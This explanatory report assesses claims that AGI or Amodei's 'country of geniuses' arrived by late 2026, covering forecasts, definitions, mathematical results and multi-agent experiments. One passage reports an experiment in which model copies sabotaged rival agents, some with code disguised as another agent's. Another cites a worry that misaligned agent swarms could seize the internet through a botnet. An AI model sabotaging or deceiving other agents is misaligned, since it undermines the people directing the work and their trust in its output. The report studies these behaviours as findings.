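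Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that, on the public evidence, Astra hasn't achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. If she's right about the definitions, however, no one can conclude that Astra falls short either, and the claim can't be decided yet.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If the standard for AGI is human-level ability, matching an experienced AI researcher at everything he asks of it would be remarkable, but Goertzel still had to decide what to ask. Demis Hassabis has suggested a much harder test of originality, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity.

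Halperin looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise them by about a point. If investors believed that AI would soon add five points to growth, real rates should have jumped, but Astra's release barely moved them. Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This is useful evidence of what investors expect, but weaker evidence of whether Astra is AGI, because investors could be wrong or could expect companies to take many years to put it to use.

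Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Walsh agreed that AGI was a marketing term but thought it still mattered to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Does the disagreement itself tell us anything?

Huxiu's commentary argues that the dispute is evidence that AGI has not arrived, because people would have stopped arguing if AI had crossed the threshold. Instead, six leading evaluations point to six different conclusions, and three OpenAI executives gave three different answers about how far along the company was.

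The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving interprets disagreement about whether AGI has arrived as a sign that it is near. He compares progress toward AGI to driving to the Bay Area. From far away, everyone agrees on roughly where it is and that they aren't there yet. Closer in, one passenger may say they've arrived while another says they have an hour to go, because they disagree about where its borders are. They disagree because they are near enough for the exact border to matter, which doesn't mean the Bay Area is unreal.

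Irving's border comparison better explains why the argument over AGI grew so loud in September 2026, when nobody had to ask whether a pocket calculator was AGI. But people would argue both just before and just after crossing the border, so the argument is little evidence of which side we're on. It is evidence against our being far from the border on either side.

Astra is well past the human level in mathematics and short of it in lasting memory, so some of the people arguing about whether AGI has arrived are judging different abilities. A few of them also have a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia's chief executive would have had reasons to announce AGI early even if everyone had agreed on a definition.

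If Irving is right and AI keeps improving, people who define AGI differently should eventually agree on whether it has arrived, including those, like Walsh, who have said what would change their minds. If they are still divided after several more years of improvement, they probably never meant the same thing by "AGI".

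## What the "country of geniuses" forecast says, by when and how likely

Dario Amodei has described the AI he is forecasting much more fully than OpenAI's leaders have described AGI. He published his definition in October 2024 and repeated it almost word for word in January 2026. His dates and his confidence are less clear. The best-known version of the forecast, that powerful AI will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, comes from an Anthropic blog post, which attributes it to an essay in which Amodei made a weaker claim.

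### The definition

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described how AI might improve health, poverty and peace in the five to ten years after it became powerful enough, so he had to say what "powerful enough" meant. He avoided the term AGI, which Amodei called imprecise in a footnote and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype". His powerful AI is a model, or several models that interact, with these properties:

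1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, maths, engineering and writing.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely uses, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
3. It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when a smart employee would.
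4. It has no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together.
6. It takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and other software may slow it down.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

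Some of these properties were never in much doubt. Amodei based the speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. He based the millions of copies on the size companies' computing clusters were expected to reach by about 2027. Scoring the forecast by counting how many of the six properties have come true therefore gives it credit for things that were already true or planned.

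The hardest property to meet is probably remote work, because the AI must do every task better than the best humans, and the tasks include making videos, directing experiments and giving people instructions. An AI could outthink Nobel laureates in most sciences and still fail because it makes videos only as well as a good professional.

In March 2025, Anthropic used an easier definition in its response to the White House science office's request for ideas about AI policy. The submission (Anthropic, 2025) required powerful AI only to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, not to exceed them. It kept the list of interfaces but dropped the requirement to beat the most capable people, and its four listed properties didn't include speed or the number of copies. A brilliant but slow model that could run in only a few hundred copies would therefore meet the submission's definition but not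 the essay's. In January 2026, Amodei returned to the original definition.

### Six dates, no probabilities

The October 2024 essay has one sentence about timing. Anthropic made its submission to the White House on 6 March 2025 and also summarised it in a blog post. Amodei wrote about the subject again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay about the risks of powerful AI, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he argued that lawmakers were moving too slowly.

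None of these forecasts gives a probability, so the last column of the table estimates one. For the 2025 documents, the estimates loosely follow AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who compared the documents' wording in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The others are rough readings, and a reasonable person could put any of them 10 or 20 percentage points higher or lower.

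| Source | Wording | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", but "could take much longer" | 10–25% by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | At least 25% by the end of 2027 |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | About 80% by January 2029 |
| Anthropic's blog post, March 2025 | "we expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027" | More than 50% by about April 2027 |
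| Amodei, January 2026 | "a decent chance" within one to two years, "a very strong chance" in the next few | 30–50% by January 2028, 80% or more by about 2029 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely" if AI's scaling laws continue for "a year or two longer" | More than 50% by June 2028, if they do |

The blog post introduces the forecast with "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes", but he had written only that powerful AI could come that early, not that he expected it to. The post also states the forecast more strongly than the submission it summarises. Huxiu's commentary, like many others, presents the stronger version as Amodei's own view. That may be close to right, because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still believed something like it, according to Redwood Research.

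Journalists have also made Amodei's forecast sound more certain than he did. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive "within a year or two". But he wrote in the essay Axios was describing that he did not mean powerful AI was definitely coming that soon.

The forecast dates have also moved later. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away and presented this as what he had said in *Machines of Loving Grace*. But one to two years from that essay's publication in October 2024 ends in October 2026. From January 2026, the same range runs from January 2027 to January 2028, and the "year or two" in his June essay ends in June 2028. The middle of the range was about 18 months away in both January and June.

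That doesn't prove he changed his mind. Suppose he has always given powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 25 percent by April 2027, 45 percent by January 2028, 60 percent by June 2028 and 80 percent by January 2029. Those probabilities fit every line in the table except the blog post's, which implies more than 50 percent by April 2027. So either Anthropic's blog overstated his view, or he became less confident about early 2027 and didn't announce it.

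The June forecast is also conditional. Scaling laws are the observation that AI gets predictably better as companies train it with more computing power, and Amodei called powerful AI likely if they continue. If "likely" means 70 percent and he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they continue, the chance of powerful AI by mid-2028 through that route is 56 percent. If it hasn't arrived by then, he could attribute the miss to either of two very different mistakes, expecting the laws to continue or misjudging how far they would take AI.

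### What Amodei has said since September

There is no sign that Amodei has withdrawn the forecast or given a new date. The blog post with the strong wording was still online in late November 2026. In the autumn, though, he put most of his effort into slowing AI down, which could delay what he forecast.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027, close to the old forecast. But such a swarm would need to be very good at hacking, not at biology or writing novels, so its arrival wouldn't show that powerful AI had arrived.

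PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two" before models reached "critical levels of capability". If those levels include powerful AI, his remark implies that he thought in September that it hadn't arrived. He also called AI's exponential growth a warning sign in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. According to the accompanying video's title, he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. This suggests that slow progress had not led him to push his date back.

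On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" and proposed legal speed limits on using AI to improve AI. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed some of its own training. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company has put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

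A six-week delay hardly matters to the forecast. It would move a deadline at the end of April 2027 to the middle of June, and only if the delayed model was the one that would have qualified as powerful AI. The forecast also isn't limited to Anthropic, so OpenAI or Google could fulfill it first. A legally required wait could matter much more. If four successive generations of models each had to wait 60 to 90 days, powerful AI could come 8 to 12 months later.

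Anthropic's business plans, however, give it a reason not to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the document the company filed before going public that its core plan was to have AI improve AI. According to his reading, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this, and it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it announced the six-week delay, so it has been slightly more willing to slow down alone than he expected.

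A deliberate slowdown makes the forecast harder to refute. If powerful AI hasn't appeared by the middle of 2027, Amodei could say that it would have appeared without the slowdown, and nobody could test that claim. He could avoid this problem by publishing two probabilities now, one for a world that slows down and one for a world that doesn't. A cruder rule would extend the deadline only by the length of any delay the leading companies had announced.

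### What the definition leaves open

Amodei didn't say whether an AI has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner on typical problems or only on its best ones. His examples are things the AI "can" do, such as proving unsolved theorems, so an AI that proved one famous theorem and failed at the next fifty would meet that example. For remote work, though, he required top skill in "all" the tasks, so one weakness would disqualify it. The comparison with laureates doesn't help much either, because there is no Nobel Prize in maths, programming or engineering, and most laureates in medicine would be worse at programming than an ordinary programmer.

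He answered in a footnote to the January essay that AI is advancing fairly uniformly in every direction, so an uneven profile may not matter in the end. If he's right, the forecast will come true at about the same time under the strict and generous readings; otherwise, his supporters could announce powerful AI years before his critics accept it.

The copies must be able to work together, since Amodei wrote that they could collaborate as people do. He didn't say how well. A million copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which would make them much less useful than a million people who catch each other's mistakes. Amodei suggested training groups of copies for different jobs, which might help. Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, considered a weaker reading in which the AI is as smart as a laureate but lacks the variety of thought found in a large company. Such an AI could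 do any one job but couldn't run the whole company without a lot of human help. He rejected that reading because it doesn't fit the word "country".

The size of the country is also vague. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of about 10 million people. In January, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who take ten actions for every one of ours, which would equal the work of 500 million people.

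It also isn't clear whose time counts when a task takes "hours, days, or weeks". METR's time horizons use the time a skilled person would need, but Amodei could have meant the time the AI spends working. At 10 to 100 times human speed, an AI would do 10 to 100 weeks of human work in a week. An AI that can complete a task that would take a person a week might therefore meet the requirement or fall short of it by a factor of 10 to 100.

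An unreleased system would probably count towards the forecast, even if its developer kept it secret. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would "emerge" or "be built", without saying that anyone could buy it, and Amodei added in January that many of its effects on society might come a few years after the technology. Greenblatt thought strong public evidence would appear soon after such a system was built, because companies would want to release it or something close to it. Outsiders might still need several months after early 2027 to tell whether a forecast for that date had come true.

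"Early 2027" has no agreed end. Greenblatt read it as the first third of the year, but was willing to allow the first half and call the forecast false only if AI obviously fell short at the start of July. Anthropic had written "2027" without "early" in its submission, so that version of the forecast could come true as late as December. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic named anyone to judge whether the forecast came true.

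### Is a rough warning good enough?

Amodei defended rough predictions in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that he was offering educated guesses, many of which would be wrong in their details, because a concrete picture advances discussion more than a heavily hedged, abstract one. He was writing about what AI would do after it arrived, but the argument also applies to dates. In June he added that AI can go from a toy to a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. If he had waited until he was sure of the date, his warning would have come too late to be useful.

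Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. In late 2025 he knew of no other AI company with an official one. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, which he considered very unlikely but still very concerning. Governments would have a reason to prepare whether Amodei or Greenblatt was right, so the forecast doesn't need to be precise to serve as a warning.

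The forecast needs to be precise if people are going to use it to decide how far to trust Amodei next time. Suppose you start out thinking he and Greenblatt are equally likely to have the better picture of AI. The table shows your probability that Amodei has the better picture once you know whether powerful AI arrived by early 2027.

| Chance Amodei gave it | If it arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
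| 25% | 81% | 44% |
| 50% | 89% | 35% |

Both rows are fair, because a forecaster who takes a bigger risk gains more from being right and loses more from being wrong. But Amodei used both "we expect" and "could", so his supporters can choose the row once the outcome is known, without being dishonest. If powerful AI arrives, they can quote "we expect" and claim the 89 percent. If it doesn't, they can quote "could" and fall only to 44 percent.

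Greenblatt asked only that the people who made the forecast admit it was wrong and change their views if it fails. Amodei could make that easier by giving a probability before the date passes. "Thirty percent by the end of April 2027" would alarm a government about as much as "could come as early as 2026" did, and everyone would know how to score it in May 2027.

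## How far the systems of late 2026 fit the "country of geniuses" description

In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Proving unsolved theorems is the first example in Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI, so that part of his forecast has held up well. The systems of late 2026 are also fast enough to meet the definition and can control physical equipment, but they haven't yet been shown to do remote work better than the best people, and large groups of them still interfere with each other's work.

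The table restates each part of the definition as something people could observe. The verdicts are based on systems from several companies, which favors the forecast because Amodei had in mind a single model or a few that interact.

| Property | What would satisfy it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Repeated discoveries that leading specialists had tried and failed to make, in at least three of his five example fields | Partly met |
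| Better than the most capable people at all remote work | Beating top professionals at a random sample of remote jobs | Not met |
| Finishes tasks of hours, days or weeks alone | Completing most ordinary week-long assignments, and asking questions when a smart employee would | Partly met |
| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Running a real experiment through a computer | Met |
| Can run as millions of copies | Two million copies at work on the computers that trained the model | Not tested |
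| Works at 10 to 100 times human speed | Producing work at least ten times as fast as a skilled person | Met |
| Copies collaborate as people do | A large team succeeding at work that is hard to split up | Partly met |

### Mathematics and physics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below any number is never far off. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had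 accepted it.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. An older technique, Stepanov's method, proves a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. This kind of repeated zero has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

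However, MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the work, moving it away from an easier area of mathematics and into another where a pair of ideas could perhaps be combined. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis in August, it failed, though the attempt led to a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published. The model may have improved by November, so we can't tell how much of the difference Alpöge made. It's fair to call the proof a collaboration in which the AI had an idea that would have made a human mathematician famous.

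The Riemann Hypothesis result is less likely to be a fluke because AI has produced other results in mathematics. AI had already proved a weaker version, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and human experts have worked through that proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work and OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's models also found a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

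It is harder to judge how much people contributed to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. They were building on a program started by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

AI meets Amodei's standard in mathematics, even if we give generous credit to the humans who helped. It has produced several results that the best specialists had wanted for decades, and hundreds of smaller ones with hardly any guidance.

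The systems also look strong in physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 research calculations. People had chosen these well-defined problems and written them out, so they test an AI's ability to do a physicist's calculations more than its ability to make discoveries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) provides better evidence of discovery. It reports that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release.

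### The other fields

Amodei also named biology, programming, engineering and writing. In biology, a result comparable to the Riemann proof would be a mechanism or treatment that leading laboratories had missed, along with the experiments to confirm it. Astra's record scores on biology benchmarks don't show whether it can do this, because whoever writes a benchmark question must already know the answer. Biologists also have no equivalent of Lean, which lets a computer check a proof in a day or two. Checking a claim about living cells usually means waiting for someone to grow them.

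Anthropic says its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. An ordinary engineer could do that in a good week. The work would be comparable to a Nobel laureate's only if the devices did something that the best engineers had tried and failed to achieve.

Programming is the hardest part of the description to judge. Anthropic says the same models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. But Amodei's example was writing difficult codebases from scratch, and the models have done much worse at that. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces made no sense to players, and they were far too hard to learn. The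 paper concludes that the models had poor taste in this area and needed significant human direction. The experiment used models from before Fable 5.2, so the result may already be out of date.

Fiction, where Amodei expected "extremely good novels", is probably the weakest field. In the same Anthropic research, several agents in several runs of a writers' workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI #196* that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. A blind test would be better evidence than one critic's opinion. A publisher could submit AI novels to a literary prize under pen names, with the organisers' consent, and see whether any reached the shortlist.

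So AI clearly passes in one of the five fields. Counting programming and engineering too would make three, which is "most" of them, but neither of those two has a result comparable to the Riemann proof.

### Remote work

Remote work is probably the hardest property to meet, since a system that is weak at even one task fails it. The AGI Society lists several relevant results for GPT-6 Astra, including the 72.6 percent on computer use and 41.4 percent on office automation discussed earlier, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. These scores are from September, and newer models may do better.

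A system that fails more than half of a set of office tasks is unlikely to be the best office worker in the world, although a score below 100 doesn't prove that it is worse than people, who might do no better on the same test. To show that its system was the best, a company would have to give top professionals the same tasks and show that the system outperformed them, then repeat the comparison for directing a laboratory technician, ordering materials and making a film. Until someone has done this, the sensible verdict is that AI hasn't met the standard.

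### Working alone for days

The best evidence on long tasks comes from the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. Anthropic published the result in September. The mathematics wasn't new, but the agents had to fill in every step that human authors skip, and they proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process.

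According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities ("push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon") or offered encouragement. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument, and the second checked the point and dropped its plan.

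The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

Human help mattered most before the successful run began. In the first attempts, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researcher Tianyi Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that his group at Columbia University had designed. It tracks which statements depend on which others, so an agent can always find one that is ready to prove. I'm inclined to call this autonomy in most senses of the word, because an employee who needs a good project-management system is still doing the job, but it broke down easily in the first attempts.

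A smart employee also asks for clarification at the right moment. Anthropic tested something close to this by giving three copies of a model the same software and telling each to translate it into a different programming language. None knew about the others. Every model tested soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing it and began sabotaging its rivals, in some cases with code disguised as another agent's. A sensible person would have stopped to ask the boss what was happening. Newer models recovered much better. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or was never resolved.

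The systems therefore partly fit the description on long tasks. Agents can work for days when they get automated feedback on whether each step is right, but they are less dependable when the instructions conflict. METR's time horizons, which the next section covers, give a broader measure.

### Laboratory equipment

Amodei's definition requires only that the AI "can control" tools, robots or laboratory equipment through a computer, and AI could do that before he wrote it. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues connected a system based on GPT-4 to laboratory robots. The system planned and ran chemical reactions that join carbon atoms. People carried plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

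This property is easy to meet because it doesn't specify how skilled the system must be. Google DeepMind's robot model met it too, although its robot failed in almost two thirds of its attempts to screw in a light bulb. Directing experiments better than the best scientists is a much harder test, which Amodei included under remote work.

### How many copies, and how fast?

Amodei wrote that the computers used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

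copies = chips × output per chip ÷ output per copy

Output here means tokens per second, where a token is the fragment of a word that a model writes at each step.

The two Fermat projects provide figures for estimating output per copy. The 11-day run used about 6 billion output tokens, or 6,300 a second for the whole team. Anthropic says only that "dozens" of agents took part. If there were 50, each wrote about 126 tokens a second. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents produced the proof again in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens, or about 19 tokens a second each.

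We assume that one large datacenter has 400,000 chips, the number Jensen Huang said OpenAI would use next, and that all of them run copies of one model. The output per chip is a guess that has to allow for the time chips spend processing what the agents read. The table uses three values, each ten times the last.

| Output per chip (tokens per second) | Copies that write 126 tokens a second | Copies that write 19 tokens a second |
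|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63,000 | 410,000 |
| 200 | 630,000 | 4.1 million |
| 2,000 | 6.3 million | 41 million |

The number of copies could be anywhere from 63,000 to 41 million. Two million copies would need about 97 tokens a second from each chip if they worked like the larger team, and 630 if they worked like the smaller one. Millions of copies are plausible, but a company would have to publish its real output per chip to show whether that many could run.

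The right-hand column has more copies but no more output. Agents in the larger team may have written less because they spent more time waiting for Lean or for instructions, or because the newer model needed fewer words. Counting copies overstates a datacenter's workforce when many of them are waiting.

Speed is easier to judge. A typist at 60 words a minute writes about 1.3 tokens a second, if three words make four tokens. The Fermat agents averaged roughly 15 to 95 times that rate over whole runs, including any waiting time. This is almost exactly Amodei's range. Anthropic's newest models also have a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast.

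An AI can write quickly without making fast progress, because it can be wordy. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines, and within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000, Mowshowitz reports. But agents have also finished projects quickly. Even if people had needed only one year to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents, which took 11 days, would have been 33 times as fast. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that its agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Both figures compare a team of agents with a human community, so they measure the speed of the project, not of one copy of the AI.

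### Why a million copies might not make a country

Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model share blind spots. When its researchers launched 30 agents together on the fantasy game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working version of the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, researchers told each agent in a group to make something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

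A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose *n* copies each estimate the same quantity and someone takes the average. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, the average is only as accurate as one from this many independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a million copies together are as accurate as ten independent estimators. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 raises that number to 100. Shared errors matter less when a computer can check the work, because one correct proof is enough no matter how many copies fail. But a million copies might still all try the same approach and fail.

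Copies also have to share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that those all four shared favoured the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 percent. Committees of people make the same mistake, so in this respect the copies collaborate as humans do.

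Coordination also uses computing power. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task, because they duplicate background information and send each other messages. If that ratio held for a whole datacenter, a million copies working in teams would do as much work as 100,000 to 330,000 working alone. Agents can also have trouble sharing equipment. In one experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

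Physical experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent on thinking and paperwork and four on waiting for cells, animals and patients. An AI that does the first part 100 times as fast still needs just over four years, so the whole project goes about 2.5 times as fast. More copies could work on other drugs in the meantime if there were enough laboratories and patients. Amodei's definition explicitly allows for such delays, so they don't count against the forecast, but they do limit what the "country of geniuses" could achieve in its first few years.

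Teams of agents already divide work successfully. In the second Fermat run, nobody directed the 1,000 agents. One was the lead and 999 were helpers, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They had a head start, because Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 results from the first run. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders to keep going. Still, three months earlier, Anthropic had needed a special platform and a researcher to get dozens of agents through the same proof.

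Agents can also specialise. Anthropic asked a team of 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and they built their own tools and concentrated on particular kinds of flaw. The team found 266 flaws, and agents that searched separately, using about a quarter as many tokens, found 21. But the team could look anywhere, while the separate agents had to stay in the core code. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team found flaws that the separate agents missed.

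However, the work of proving theorems and finding security flaws is unusually easy to divide among agents. Each theorem has an exact statement, and a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. The parts of a game depend on each other, and the teams struggled to build one. As they grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of their changes that made it into the finished game fell, steeply for two older models. Two newer models avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in that test, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted, but its game was as poor as the others.

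## Ryan Greenblatt's month-by-month test of the forecast

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research listed what AI would have to achieve, month by month, for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 to come true. He gave the forecast about a 6 percent chance. A year later, the tasks AI can complete on its own are much shorter than his timetable required, though longer than he expected. But one outside estimate suggests that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic about as much as the timetable required, and far more than Greenblatt expected.

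### Three kinds of automation

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt turned Amodei's description of powerful AI into three kinds of work that it should be able to automate:

1. AI research. AI can advance the field without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would with the same data and computing power.
2. Remote scientific work. In most relevant fields, AI can do nearly all the research that people at any one company or laboratory could do remotely, once it knows the background.
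3. Remote office work. AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, and enough copies can run to do perhaps a quarter of that work in America.

Greenblatt thought AI research would be the easiest field in which to judge AI's abilities, because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can and their employees will know whether it worked. An insurance company might take much longer to give an AI the background it needs, so for a while nobody could tell whether the AI was incapable or just lacked that background.

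He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the three. But powerful AI should be able to do all three, so if AI can run Anthropic's research by then but can't do most office jobs, the forecast will have neither clearly failed nor come true. Anthropic and its critics would do well to agree now on what to call that result.

### Working backward from March 2027

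Apart from Amodei's prediction about how much code AI would write, Anthropic had published almost no predictions for 2026 that could serve as an early test, so Greenblatt made some on its behalf. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, because he thought Amodei expected progress to follow a similar path.

He judged that powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, falls halfway between two milestones in the scenario, a superhuman AI researcher and a superhuman remote worker. The scenario reaches that halfway point in September 2027. Greenblatt also thought that real AI in October 2025 was only as good as the scenario's AI of June 2025. Real AI would therefore have 17 months, from October 2025 to March 2027, to make the progress that takes 27 months in the scenario:

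17 ÷ 27 = 0.63, or roughly 60 percent

Greenblatt compressed everything in between by the same proportion. In the scenario, AI can do all research engineering (the programming behind experiments and training runs) by March 2027, 21 months after June 2025. Sixty percent of 21 months is about 13, which leads to November 2026. He adjusted some dates by judgment and put this one in December.

| Date | Engineering speed-up | Work that AI usually completes | When Greenblatt expected this |
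|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Tasks of 1.5 hours | About then |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Tasks of a day | December 2026 |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Tasks of two weeks | Late 2027 to mid-2028 |
| September 2026 | 5 | Tasks of many months | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| December 2026 | – | All research engineering | 2029 or 2030 |
| February 2027 | – | All AI research | About a 15% chance by the end of 2028 |
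| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI | More likely than not by late 2035 |

An engineering speed-up of 5 means AI is as valuable to the company as having its engineers work five times as fast at everything, including meetings. The tasks are a random sample of engineering work inside the company. A task's length is the time it would take a competent engineer who has the right skills but doesn't know the project.

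Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than in the timetable for at least the next year or two. The dates in the last column for the June, September and December milestones are rough extrapolations from that pace. By the end of 2026, he expected an engineering speed-up of 1.75 times and AI that could typically do tasks that take nearly a day. He gave about a 15 percent chance that the speed-up would exceed 10 times by then.

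The timetable is a middle path for someone who gives powerful AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by early 2027. That person must also think it could easily arrive sooner, so reaching a milestone a month or two late in 2026 wouldn't count much against the forecast. Missing several milestones by a wide margin would be significant evidence against it.

### Why he gave it 6 percent

Greenblatt based his forecast mainly on METR's time horizons. The trend he knew in 2025 suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of METR's 16-hour tasks and 80 percent of its three-hour tasks. He thought a company's own engineering tasks were harder for AI than METR's tidier ones, and guessed that he should halve the task lengths. Half of 16 hours is one working day, hence his forecast of nearly day-long tasks.

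He then looked for reasons progress might be much faster than the trend. One was a major breakthrough, but he thought breakthroughs big enough to break such a trend came closer to once a decade than once every couple of years. Another was that each doubling of the time horizon might be easier than the last, because an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely. Greenblatt found this plausible in the long run, but for the forecast to come true, it would have had to take almost full effect within about two doublings.

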